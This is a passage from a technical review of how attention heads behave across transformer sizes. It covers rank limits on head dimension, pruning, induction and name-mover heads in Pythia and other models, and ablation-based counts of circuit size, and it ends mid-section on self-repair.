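Bhojanapalli and colleagues use matrix rank to explain why small heads do harm. For a sequence of T tokens, a head's query-key scores form a T × T table. If the head dimension is d, the table has rank at most d, so all its rows are linear combinations of at most d rows. They prove that when d is at least T and the token vectors are linearly independent, for any set of positive attention weights there are query and key matrices that produce it. When d is smaller than T, a head can't produce some attention patterns.

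The case d = 1 shows why. Each query and key is then a single number, and a score is their product. Suppose three earlier tokens have keys 1, 2 and 3. A positive query gives the highest score to the token with key 3, and a negative query gives it to the token with key 1, so the head can never attend mainly to the token with key 2.

At a fixed width, the bottleneck begins when the number of heads exceeds the width divided by the sequence length. BERT-Large has a width of 1,024 and was pre-trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens, so its threshold is 8 heads. Its performance fell when it had more heads than that.

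The agreement may be a coincidence. Zheng and colleagues used a width of 768 and sequences of 512 tokens, which gives a threshold of 1.5 heads, yet their model kept improving up to 12 heads. The theorem is about arbitrary attention patterns, and a useful head may need only a few simple ones. If a head has two dimensions, for example, its keys can lie around a circle, and a long enough query pointing at any one of them will put nearly all the attention there. So the rank argument gives a reason to expect that adding heads will eventually raise the loss, but it doesn't predict at what number of heads this will happen.

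Adding more heads can't always make up for each head having fewer dimensions. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, describe a function that one full-rank head can represent but low-rank heads can't approximate unless their number is exponential in the width. For short contexts, adding layers solves the problem. But according to *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025), softmax attention gains less and less from a larger head dimension, especially on long sequences.

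*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theory for the other half of the curve, where more heads help. It considers tasks such as adding the largest and smallest numbers in a list, which takes two separate searches. A one-layer transformer with two heads can use one head for each search. In general, a transformer needs D heads to do a task with D searches efficiently. With that many, the number of parameters needed to reach an error of ε grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent doesn't depend on the length of the list. With fewer heads, the exponent grows in proportion to the length.

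When a model with a single head of dimension 2 does two searches over a list of 1,000 numbers, the lower bound on its parameter count has an exponent of 61, so halving the error multiplies that bound by 2^61. With a head of dimension 64, the exponent is about 2.8. A larger head dimension can therefore partly make up for having too few heads.

This result covers a single layer, and for any one task it predicts a threshold at D heads, not a power law. But a language model handles many tasks, and the average loss over tasks with different thresholds could still be smooth, as it is in the quantization model.

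### Removing heads after training

In 2019, long before Chen and colleagues fitted their curves, Michel, Levy and Neubig found that they could remove most heads from a trained model at test time with little loss of accuracy. That same year, Voita and colleagues found that a few specialised heads contributed most to the model's performance, and they pruned the others during training. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) reports that earlier work often found one head per layer sufficient. These results suggested that models have far more heads than they need.

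Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, tested whether training fewer heads from the start works as well. They trained small four-layer transformers to classify text, with a constant head dimension of 16 and ten seeds per setting. On a sentiment task, models with 10 heads per layer averaged 82.13% accuracy and models with 32 heads averaged 81.95%. When they cut the trained 32-head models down to the 10 most important heads in each layer, accuracy dropped to 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 7 points across seeds. Fine-tuning the cut models brought accuracy back to 81.5%, so 10 heads per layer were enough for this task once the model had trained with only those heads.

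This doesn't contradict Chen's curve. For a 470M model, the curve predicts that going from 10 to 32 heads lowers the loss by about 0.06, and a difference that small could easily fail to show up in accuracy on a simple classification task. Boya and colleagues' second task is even less informative. Models with either head count scored about 70%, while always giving the more common answer scores 68%. In an earlier version, the 10-head models did better (p = 0.04), but this was because the 32-head models overfitted slightly more. Training settings can evidently produce a difference between head counts, which is a reason to worry about the single learning rate in Chen's experiments.

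Whether a head counts as redundant also depends on how researchers measure the effect of removing it. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing heads identified as redundant using a benchmark preserved performance on that benchmark. But it also greatly reduced how many training passages the models reproduced word for word, so those heads had been doing something the benchmark didn't measure. Removing heads at random severely damaged language modelling. Testing heads one at a time can also mislead, because if two heads do the same job, a model may perform well until both are removed.

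Later pruning methods consider which heads to remove, not just how many. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, remove heads only from the higher layers and rescale the token vectors to compensate. They report better results than other structured pruning methods on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For models with grouped-query attention, *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes heads in groups, each consisting of a KV head and all the query heads that use it.

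Removing KV heads may also do more harm in models that already have few. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models*, reduced the KV heads in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, from four to two and had the model reconstruct approximations of the original four. After further training, it scored 6.5 points lower on average than an uncompressed version given the same training. An extra stage of recovery training on a trillion tokens narrowed the gap to 2.0 points.

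Chen's law predicts how the loss changes when a model is trained with a different number of heads, whereas pruning measures the effect of removing heads after training. According to the formula for the 1.2B model, training with 31 heads per layer instead of 32 raises the loss by 0.001. The model trained with 31 heads can learn to use them differently, so the formula doesn't predict the effect of deleting a head from the trained 32-head model, which depends heavily on the head deleted. The loss at 32 heads could come from 32 equally useful heads or from 5 important ones and 27 that do very little, and the formula would be the same. The law could therefore hold perfectly even if no individual head followed any law.

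## Do the same kinds of head appear in models of every size?

Several kinds of head appear in models of very different sizes, and they tend to form after similar amounts of training. There is much weaker evidence that their number or strength follows a scaling law. These are the main types that researchers have studied in models of more than one size.

| Head type | What it does | Models | Result |
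|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it | 13M–13B | Present in models with two or more layers, at similar times |
| Previous-token (1-back) | Attends to the token just before the current one | 14M–410M | Forms slightly earlier in larger models, whose best head scores higher |
| Name-mover | Copies the name that completes a sentence | 160M–2.8B | Similar timing |
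| Copy-suppression | Lowers the probability of an earlier token that the model already expects | 160M–2.8B | Similar timing, varying strength |
| Successor | Promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | Up to 2.8B | Similar timing |
| Retrieval | Copies requested information from a long context | Several families | About 5% of heads |
| Function-vector | Carries a summary of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate | 70M–6.9B | Distinct from induction heads but correlated with them |

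### How two heads make an induction circuit

In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction circuit predicts "sat" in three steps.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At "sat", it reads "cat" and adds a record to the residual stream that the previous token was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the stream, which now includes that record. At the second "cat", its query matches the keys of tokens that came after "cat", so it attends to "sat".
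3. The head's value and output matrices copy the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "sat".

An ordinary one-layer model can't do this. A key depends only on the stream at its own position, and before the first attention layer, the stream at "sat" contains no information about "cat".

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a test of this account in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the Redwood team replaced the previous-token head's attention pattern with one that always attends to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the head causes. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Extending the rule to match pairs of tokens recovered another 10%. The simple description of the previous-token head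 is therefore nearly complete, but these rules miss part of what the induction head does.

Induction heads can also work in another way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that the first head finds an earlier copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. They define induction heads only by behaviour, so the term covers both mechanisms, and two models with induction heads don't necessarily have the same circuit.

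### Induction heads from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with one training run for each. Six form a series from 13 million parameters and 4 layers to 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. The rest have one to six layers, some with MLP blocks and some without. Induction heads formed in all the ordinary models with at least two layers.

Induction heads formed abruptly, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, though at about 1 to 3 billion in the small models. In the same window, the models became much better at using their context. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, enough to cause a visible bump in the loss curve.

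One-layer models never formed induction heads and never learned to use their context much. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that one-layer transformers don't follow the loss law that fits deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues suggest that the missing induction heads explain this. If they are right, this is a rare case where a component explains an exception to a whole-model scaling law.

They tested the connection by changing the architecture so that a single layer is enough. In the modified models, a head's key for token j is

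s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j−1)

where k(j) is the ordinary key and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "sat" can now include information about "cat" without the help of an earlier head. With this change, a one-layer model went through the same abrupt improvement, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that one-layer models normally lack a way to match on the previous token.

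The ablations also support a causal role for induction heads, but only in small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the improvement from context came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, but none on the 13M-to-13B series. The largest model in that series has 50 times as many heads as the smallest and about 1,000 times as many parameters, so ablating every head in it would take about 50,000 times as much computation as in the smallest. Their evidence that induction heads drive the use of context in large models is therefore mainly correlational.

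The evidence for similar timing across the series is also imprecise. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of these models at step counts that doubled each time, so they could only locate the change to within a factor of about two. If the timing followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.1, it would shift by a factor of two over a thousandfold range of sizes, which could easily go unnoticed.

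The benefit from context, a drop in loss of about 0.4, was roughly the same in a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict every token better, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens of a text. After that, the loss falls by a similar amount at every size. A drop of 0.4 is probably harder to achieve when the loss is already low, so induction heads may not do equally difficult work in all models.

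The position of induction heads differs between models. In the small models without MLPs, they formed in the last layer. In models with MLPs and five or six layers, more of them formed in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most were in the first half. Induction heads may therefore form relatively earlier in the layers of larger models, but Olsson and colleagues fitted no formula to this trend.

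Some induction heads in the largest model also do more than copy. One attends to the corresponding word in translations between English, French and German. On the test with repeated random tokens, it finds the right token about as well as a head that copies text literally, but its copying score is 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal head. Another head finds earlier examples that follow the same pattern as the current one. Given lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit, it puts about 65% of its attention on examples of the right category. These heads were hand-picked, so we don't know how common such heads are.

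Models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads that attend to the right token but lower its probability, so they don't meet the definition of an induction head. Counting induction heads requires a cutoff on a continuous score. Scores were less sharply distributed in the larger models, so their counts would probably depend more on the cutoff.

### Different heads, same algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether whole circuits persist across sizes. They tracked circuits throughout training in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four tasks:

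- completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"
- choosing a pronoun that matches the gender of a name
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

The pronoun and verb tasks depend mostly on MLPs, so the results about heads come from the name and year tasks. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the researchers used gradients to estimate which connections between components mattered. They then found the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, scored the heads in it for each type of behaviour and added up the scores.

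In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and successor heads emerged at around the same time. Name-mover heads emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned the name task. Copy-suppression heads emerged in the same period, but at varying speeds and strengths. Tigges and colleagues normalised the summed scores over checkpoints, so their curves are better evidence of when a behaviour appears than of how many heads show it or how strongly they do.

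The researchers measured only task performance for the 6.9B and 12B models, because finding circuits would have taken too much computation. On the name task, models between 410M and 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at a pace more like the 160M model's. On the pronoun task, all models above 70M learned at roughly the same rate, as did those above 160M on the year task. Accuracy records from the original Pythia runs on four harder question sets also show the speed of learning levelling off as models grow. We can't tell from this when name-mover heads formed in the two largest models, but larger models clearly don't always learn a task sooner.

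All Pythia models train on the same data, which may be why their heads form at similar times. Tigges and colleagues count this similar timing as evidence for the quantization model, in which the frequency of a skill in the training text determines when a model learns it. However, any theory in which the data determine the order of learning would predict much the same. Olsson and colleagues retrained their small models on only books and the change occurred in the same way, so the timing doesn't seem to depend on one dataset.

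The types of head persisted in Pythia, but individual heads didn't always keep their roles. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 began to act as a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. Performance didn't fall when roles moved between heads.

To see whether the algorithm survived such changes, Tigges and colleagues tested three steps of the name task:

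1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads (which attend to earlier copies of the current token) detect that "John" appears twice.
2. A third type, S-inhibition heads, uses this information to steer the name-movers away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

At each step, they measured what share of the relevant heads' total effect came from heads of the expected types. In models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, that share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It didn't change dramatically when individual heads changed roles. The 70M model never learned the task.

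This is good evidence that the last step is the same across these sizes, because a head had to pass a specific test to count as a name-mover or copy-suppression head. The evidence for the first step is weaker, because a head only needed an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to qualify, although Tigges and colleagues also checked attention patterns by hand.

The models also differed. The 160M circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads improved performance on the name task in Pythia but worsened it in GPT-2 small, where researchers first mapped this circuit. Circuits in larger models had more components, and which components they included tended to change less during training.

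### Nine seeds at each of four sizes

Neither study can separate the effect of size from chance variation between runs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, comes closest to doing so for a type of head, using nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). Each run has 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 training steps.

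Trott gave the models sentences from ten English stories and measured how much each head attends to the previous token. If A(i, i−1) is the weight that a head puts on the previous token when it processes token i, its 1-back score for a sentence of n tokens is

R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

A score of 0.8 means the head gives, on average, 80% of its attention to the previous token. For each model and checkpoint, Trott recorded the highest score of any head.

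At all four sizes, the highest score began to rise steeply around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve with no terms for size or seed accounted for 95% of the variation. Since previous-token heads form the first half of an induction circuit, this timing fits well with the other two studies. However, Trott measured only attention patterns, so we don't know whether these heads pass information to induction heads.

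The location of these heads was less regular. In the 14M models, for instance, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across all models, heads in later layers paid less attention to the previous token on average.

Trott then fitted a straight line relating each of three quantities to the logarithm of the number of parameters. The onset is the step where the highest score begins to rise sharply, the slope is how fast it rises with the logarithm of the training step, and the peak is its maximum over training. Larger models had an earlier onset (coefficient −0.18, standard error 0.05), a steeper slope (0.01, standard error 0.003) and a higher peak (0.07, standard error 0.01).

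These fits are formulas in model size, so they are the closest thing to scaling laws in these three studies. But Trott fitted them to four model sizes and used them to test for trends, not to predict larger models. The line for the peak must also fail at some larger size, because no head can give more than 100% of its attention to the previous token.

The onset result may amount to a power law. A shift of 0.18 steps would be meaningless when the onset is near step 1,000, so the coefficient probably refers to the logarithm of the step. If both logarithms have the same base, the fitted formula is

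onset ∝ N^(−0.18)

where N is the number of parameters. These heads would then start to form about a third earlier in a model ten times as large.

This formula probably doesn't extrapolate. In the 13M-to-13B series that Olsson and colleagues studied, an exponent of −0.18 would make the onset about 3.5 times earlier in the largest model than in the smallest. That is hard to reconcile with the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that the models shared. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads in a different family of models, so this doesn't refute Trott's result, but the effect of size on timing may well level off above 410M.

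### A higher peak or just more heads?

All three of Trott's measures use the best head in each model, so they are likely to change with the number of heads, which rises from 48 in Pythia 70M to 384 in Pythia 410M.

This effect could be large enough to explain the higher peak. Suppose that one in 48 heads specialises in the previous token at every size, and that the scores of specialised heads are uniformly distributed between 0.7 and 1. The 70M model would have one such head, with an expected score of 0.85. The 410M model would have eight, and the best of them would have an expected score of about 0.97. The expected top score would therefore rise by about 0.12, even though the typical specialised head would score the same in both models.

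Trott's fit gives a rise of about 0.05 between these two sizes if the logarithm is base 10, as in another of the paper's regressions, and 0.12 if it is natural. In either case, having more heads could account for the whole rise.

Averaging over nine seeds gives a more precise estimate of the maximum but doesn't remove this effect, because all nine models of a given size have the same number of heads. The other two results have the same problem. The first of eight heads to specialise will tend to do so earlier than a single head would, and a score that climbs higher from a similar starting point will usually have a steeper slope.

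If every model instead had exactly one previous-token head, having more heads in total would not raise the peak in this way. So we can't interpret the higher peak without knowing how many previous-token heads each model has. Trott's experiment does establish that these heads reliably appear at all four sizes, and at around the same time.

Testing two larger Pythia models could help show whether the peak rises because of the number of heads or because of model size itself. The 1B model has only 128 heads, while the 1.4B model has 384, as many as the 410M model. If the number of heads explains the rise, the peak should be lower in the 1B model than in the 410M model, and about the same in the 1.4B model. If model size itself matters, the peak should be higher in both. Both models also have larger heads, which could affect the result. The test would take little compute, since Trott ran the original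 analysis on a laptop.

### Constant share or constant number?

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) measures how common retrieval heads are by scoring each head on the fraction of the requested tokens that it copies from the context. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero, and only about 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. The share scoring above 0.1 was similar across models with very different total numbers of heads, from families including Llama and Yi.

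If the share is constant at 5%, the number of retrieval heads is 0.05 times the total number of heads, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The measured range is too wide to establish this. If the total number of heads grew tenfold while the share fell from 6% to 3%, the number of retrieval heads would grow only fivefold, giving an exponent of 0.7. If the share rose from 3% to 6% instead, the exponent would be 1.3.

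*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), which compares models with different head dimensions, suggests a different rule. Models with wider heads had fewer heads in total, but the number of retrieval heads didn't change significantly, so their share rose. With a head dimension of 256, the models had 8.33 retrieval heads on average over three runs.

Suppose a model has 1,000 heads of dimension 64, and 50 of them are retrieval heads. If all 1,000 were replaced with 250 heads of dimension 256, the new model would have about 13 retrieval heads under a constant share, or 50 under a constant number. The 2026 result supports a constant number, at least when only the head dimension changes. The share may still be constant among models with similar head dimensions, which are common in practice. Wider heads may also copy more tokens and so more easily pass a fixed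 cutoff for counting as retrieval heads, in which case the count would partly reflect the cutoff.

Function-vector heads may also be too varied to count as a single type. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studies them alongside induction heads in Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B and in GPT-2, and treats the two types as distinct but correlated mechanisms. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into "writers" and "cancellers". The total number of function-vector heads could therefore stay constant while the proportion of writers to cancellers changed.

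That study uses Pythia 410M, 1B and 1.4B, and the 1B model has only a third as many heads as each of the other two. If each model had eight function-vector heads, they would make up 2%, 6% and 2% of all its heads. If the share were always 5%, the models would have about 19, 6 and 19 function-vector heads. In either case, one measure would stay constant while the other changed abruptly at 1 billion parameters.

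## Do larger models spread a task over more heads?

Larger models often use more heads for a task than smaller ones, but usually a smaller share of their heads. Both patterns have exceptions, and the results depend heavily on how researchers count the heads.

Many researchers expect circuits to become more diffuse as models grow, with more components involved and each one mattering less. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, calls this the standard assumption in the field and cites a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues that found circuits in larger language models to be denser and harder to isolate. If this assumption is right, larger models are harder to reverse-engineer.

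"More diffuse" can refer to the count or to the share and, as with types of head, one can rise while the other falls. With H for the total number of heads, a power law would have the form

heads in the circuit ∝ H^γ

An exponent of 0 means that a task uses the same number of heads in models of every size, and an exponent of 1 means that it uses the same share of each model's heads. The quantization model suggests an exponent of 0 if a skill uses the same number of heads in every model that has it. The resource model, applied to heads instead of neurons, suggests an exponent of 1.

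Tigges and colleagues found some evidence that the count grows. In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the average number of components in a circuit correlated with model size on all four tasks. The correlation was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for the name and verb tasks and 0.6 for the pronoun task. They conclude that more heads have the same role in larger models. But if they used all six Pythia models in this range, correlations of 0.72 and 0.6 have p-values of about 0.1 and 0.2, so only the result for the year task is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlations also don't measure how fast the count grows, so we can't estimate γ from them.

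### Thirty-two heads out of 5,120

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, ran an early test on a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to that answer's letter. The 7B version can't do this. When it had to give a letter, it got 26% of questions right, about the same as guessing, while the 70B version got 68%.

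The researchers calculated each component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct letter. This excludes any effect the component has through later components. Forty-five components accounted for 80% of all the positive direct effects and could recover almost all of the model's performance. Thirteen were MLP blocks and the other 32 were heads, which made up 0.6% of all the heads in the model.

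This count covers only the end of the circuit. One of the 32 heads acted mostly indirectly, by supplying information to the heads that pick the letter. Any head that acts only indirectly would be missing from the count.

The standard methods worked on a model of this size, but they only partly explained the heads. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues could compress the queries and keys of such a head to three dimensions each without hurting its performance on ordinary questions, and the compressed queries and keys seemed to represent "the nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the head's behaviour.

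The study is evidence against the strongest version of the common expectation, since 32 heads is a manageable number. It can't show a trend, because the smaller Chinchilla models lack the ability.

### Ablating heads until the task fails

Venkatesh compared models of different sizes in two open families. Pythia gives every head its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention. There were three tasks:

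- the name task from the previous section, with 500 sentences
- an induction task, with 200 random sequences that contain a pair of tokens A B and end with another A
- a factual task, with 493 prompts such as "The capital of France is"

For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads and ablated them one after another from the top until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The factual task had two versions, one using all the facts a given model knew and the other using only those that all three models in its family knew. The table gives the number of ablations needed.

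| Model | Total query heads | Name task | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention-layer design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. In every column, the Qwen2.5 models needed fewer ablations than the Pythia models. On induction, Qwen2.5-7B needed 6, compared with 22 for the much smaller Pythia-1.4B.

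The Pythia rows also let us check the common expectation within one family. Between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, the induction circuit grows from 22 to 28 heads, which Venkatesh describes as the circuit becoming more distributed. But its share of all heads falls from 5.7% (22 of 384) to 2.7% (28 of 1,024). The exponent γ is about 0.25, much closer to a constant count than to a constant share. Because this exponent comes from only two models, it describes only those two.

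The other tasks don't show a steady rise. On the name task, the smallest Pythia model needed the most ablations. On the facts that each model knew, the count fell from 135 to 4, and on the shared facts it fell and then rose again. As Pythia models grow, circuits therefore appear to spread out on induction but become more concentrated on the facts each model knew.

Some of these counts seem unreliable. Pythia-160M lost 80% of its factual accuracy only after 135 of its 144 heads were removed, so it could apparently answer a good number of the questions with very few heads. On the induction task, its loss was 7.7 higher than that of random guessing, and Venkatesh concludes that it has no measurable induction circuit. But Tigges and colleagues found induction heads at work in Pythia-160M, and Olsson and colleagues found them in models a tenth of its size, so the test sequences may have been unsuitable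 for this model.

The head counts also depend on how the heads are ranked. On the name task, Venkatesh scored each head on only 20 sentences. The top head in Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of 0.77 on those sentences but 0.54 in a separate check, presumably on all 500. Errors of that size don't matter when ablating one head destroys performance, but they could easily put Pythia's many weaker heads in the wrong order and inflate the count. For induction, heads seem to be ranked by how strongly they attend to the right token, not by how much removing them hurts performance. A head can attend to the right token and contribute little, so the 22 and 28 heads may include some that the circuit doesn't need.

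### What a single ablation removes

In a grouped-query model, an ablation that sets one KV head's values to zero removes the output of every query head that shares them. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 14 query heads and two KV heads per layer, so this ablation removes seven query heads at once. The groups have six query heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the 7B model.

Venkatesh seems to have done this. The paper mentions "value zeroing" and explains that ablating one KV head ablates a whole row of query heads. Its list of the most important heads for the name task also suggests this. In each Qwen2.5 model, the top five heads all belong to one group. In the two smaller models, they are the first five heads of that group, in numerical order, as we would expect if every head in the group had received the same score.

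To compare the families, we can convert the induction results into query heads. An ablation silences one query head in Pythia but a whole group of them in Qwen. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the second ablation caused further damage, so it must have silenced a new group, bringing the total to 14 query heads. In the larger Qwen models, the six ablations could have silenced between two and six groups.

| Model | Ablations | Query heads silenced | Share of all query heads |
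|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 22 | 5.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 28 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 14 | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 12–36 | 3.6–10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 14–42 | 1.8–5.4% |

Counted this way, the two families overlap. The large gap on induction could come entirely from the unit of comparison.

The results for the name task and the facts are more extreme, since a single ablation was enough in every Qwen2.5 model. But in the two smaller models, one KV head supplies half of a layer's attention output. A fairer test would ablate half of a layer's attention in Pythia as well, or ablate the query heads in Qwen2.5 one at a time.

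When Venkatesh ablated whole layers, no single ablation removed more than 30% of Pythia-1.4B's or Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on the shared facts, which suggests that Pythia has no comparable bottleneck. However, ablating layer 16 reportedly removed 100% of Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on all the facts it knew. Those include the shared facts, so the model must have got the shared facts wrong too. Both figures can't be right unless the two versions of the task used different prompts or scoring.

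It is also unclear whether the bottleneck in Qwen2.5 is specific to one task. In the 1.5B and 7B models it lies in the first layer, and the same group of heads ranks highest for both names and facts. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so removing a large part of that output may damage almost everything the model does. Venkatesh found that ablating a random head in a middle layer did no harm, but that doesn't show whether the first-layer ablation would also ruin the model's predictions on ordinary text. If it would, the group is essential to the model, but we learn little from it about how concentrated the circuit for names or facts is.

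### Architecture or training?

Even if the two families differ in concentration, grouped-query attention may not be the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without grouped queries. The prompts in the factual task also differed, with Qwen2.5 given questions and Pythia given sentences to complete.

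Results from other models make the architectural explanation less likely. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied four sizes of Qwen3, a later family that also uses grouped-query attention. Their prompts contain sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. Some heads, which they call readers, attend from the new sentence to the labels of similar examples and copy those labels.

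They measured the model's margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Then they removed the query heads in the upper layers one at a time and counted a head as a reader if removing it lowered the margin by a statistically detectable amount.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
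| Readers as share of heads tested | 24% | 17% | 14% | 16% |
| Sum of the readers' effects on the margin | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Strongest reader's effect, as share of the margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |

These models don't concentrate this task in one or two heads. Even if every reader were as strong as the strongest one and their effects were additive, removing 80% of the margin would take at least four ablations in the smallest model and six in the largest.

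The strongest reader matters less in the 8B model than in the 0.6B model, which fits the common expectation. Gao and Gao suggest that this is because larger models favour the right label by a wider margin. With made-up labels, the margin rose from 0.3 in the smallest model to 2.4 in the largest. If the output of individual heads grows more slowly than the margin, a larger model has to use more heads. In the 4B model, for example, no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 takes at least seven heads. On this account, a task spreads over more heads because the model has become more confident, and the heads need not have become less specialised.

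The number of readers is less informative. It decreased between the two models with 288 tested heads and increased between the two with 640. Because the cutoff is based on statistical detectability, some heads also count as readers by chance. With 95% intervals, we would expect about 7 of 288 useless heads to qualify, and about 16 of 640.

Standard attention doesn't always produce diffuse circuits either. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports induction circuits of only 3 to 6 heads in a 124M version of GPT-2, 11 in Pythia 410M and 3 in Pythia 1B. Venkatesh needed 22 ablations for Pythia 1.4B, which has the same number of heads as Pythia 410M, so the twofold difference between those two results may be due to differences in method.

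*Spectral Probe-Circuits* presents its results as evidence that circuit size doesn't grow in proportion to the number of heads. That holds for the full set of models, but not for the two Pythia models. Their circuits make up a nearly constant share of the heads, at 11 of 384 (2.9%) in the smaller model and 3 of 128 (2.3%) in the larger. The larger model has the smaller circuit, but it also has only a third as many heads, so this doesn't show that induction becomes more concentrated with size.

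### A phase transition from three sizes

Venkatesh also reports a phase transition in how Qwen2.5 recalls facts. According to the paper's text, the 0.5B model relies mainly on layer 4 and takes eight ablations to break, while the 1.5B and 7B models rely on layer 0 and break after one. Ablating all of layer 0 lowered accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B and 93% in the 7B.

However, the paper's results table lists one ablation for the 0.5B model, not eight, and according to another passage, all three models need exactly one. If the correct figure is one, the number of heads stays the same as models get larger, and only their location changes. The layer ablations suggest that the change in location is real, at least in these three models.

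If eight is correct, the counts are 8, 1 and 1. Either a sudden transition or a smooth decline would produce these numbers, since a count can't go below 1. For example, a count that followed a power law with an exponent of −1.9 in the number of parameters would fall from 8 to 1 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then stay at 1. We would need several models in that range to tell the two apart.

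Each size also has only one released model, so the change may have nothing to do with size. If trained again, the 0.5B model might rely on layer 0, or the 1.5B model on layer 4.

Models in the same family may not be independent. Gao and Gao found that the five strongest readers in Qwen3-4B were in the same layers and slots as the five strongest in Qwen3-8B. The chance of this would be about one in 900 billion if the positions were random. They can't say whether the match comes from the initial weights, the order of the training data or something about the task. Whatever the cause, two models that match in this way are weaker evidence for a trend than two unrelated ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, which both rely on the first layer, may be a similar case.

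### Self-repair

Most of the counts in this section rest on ablation, which assumes that the damage reflects how much the head contributed. When a researcher removes a head, though, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

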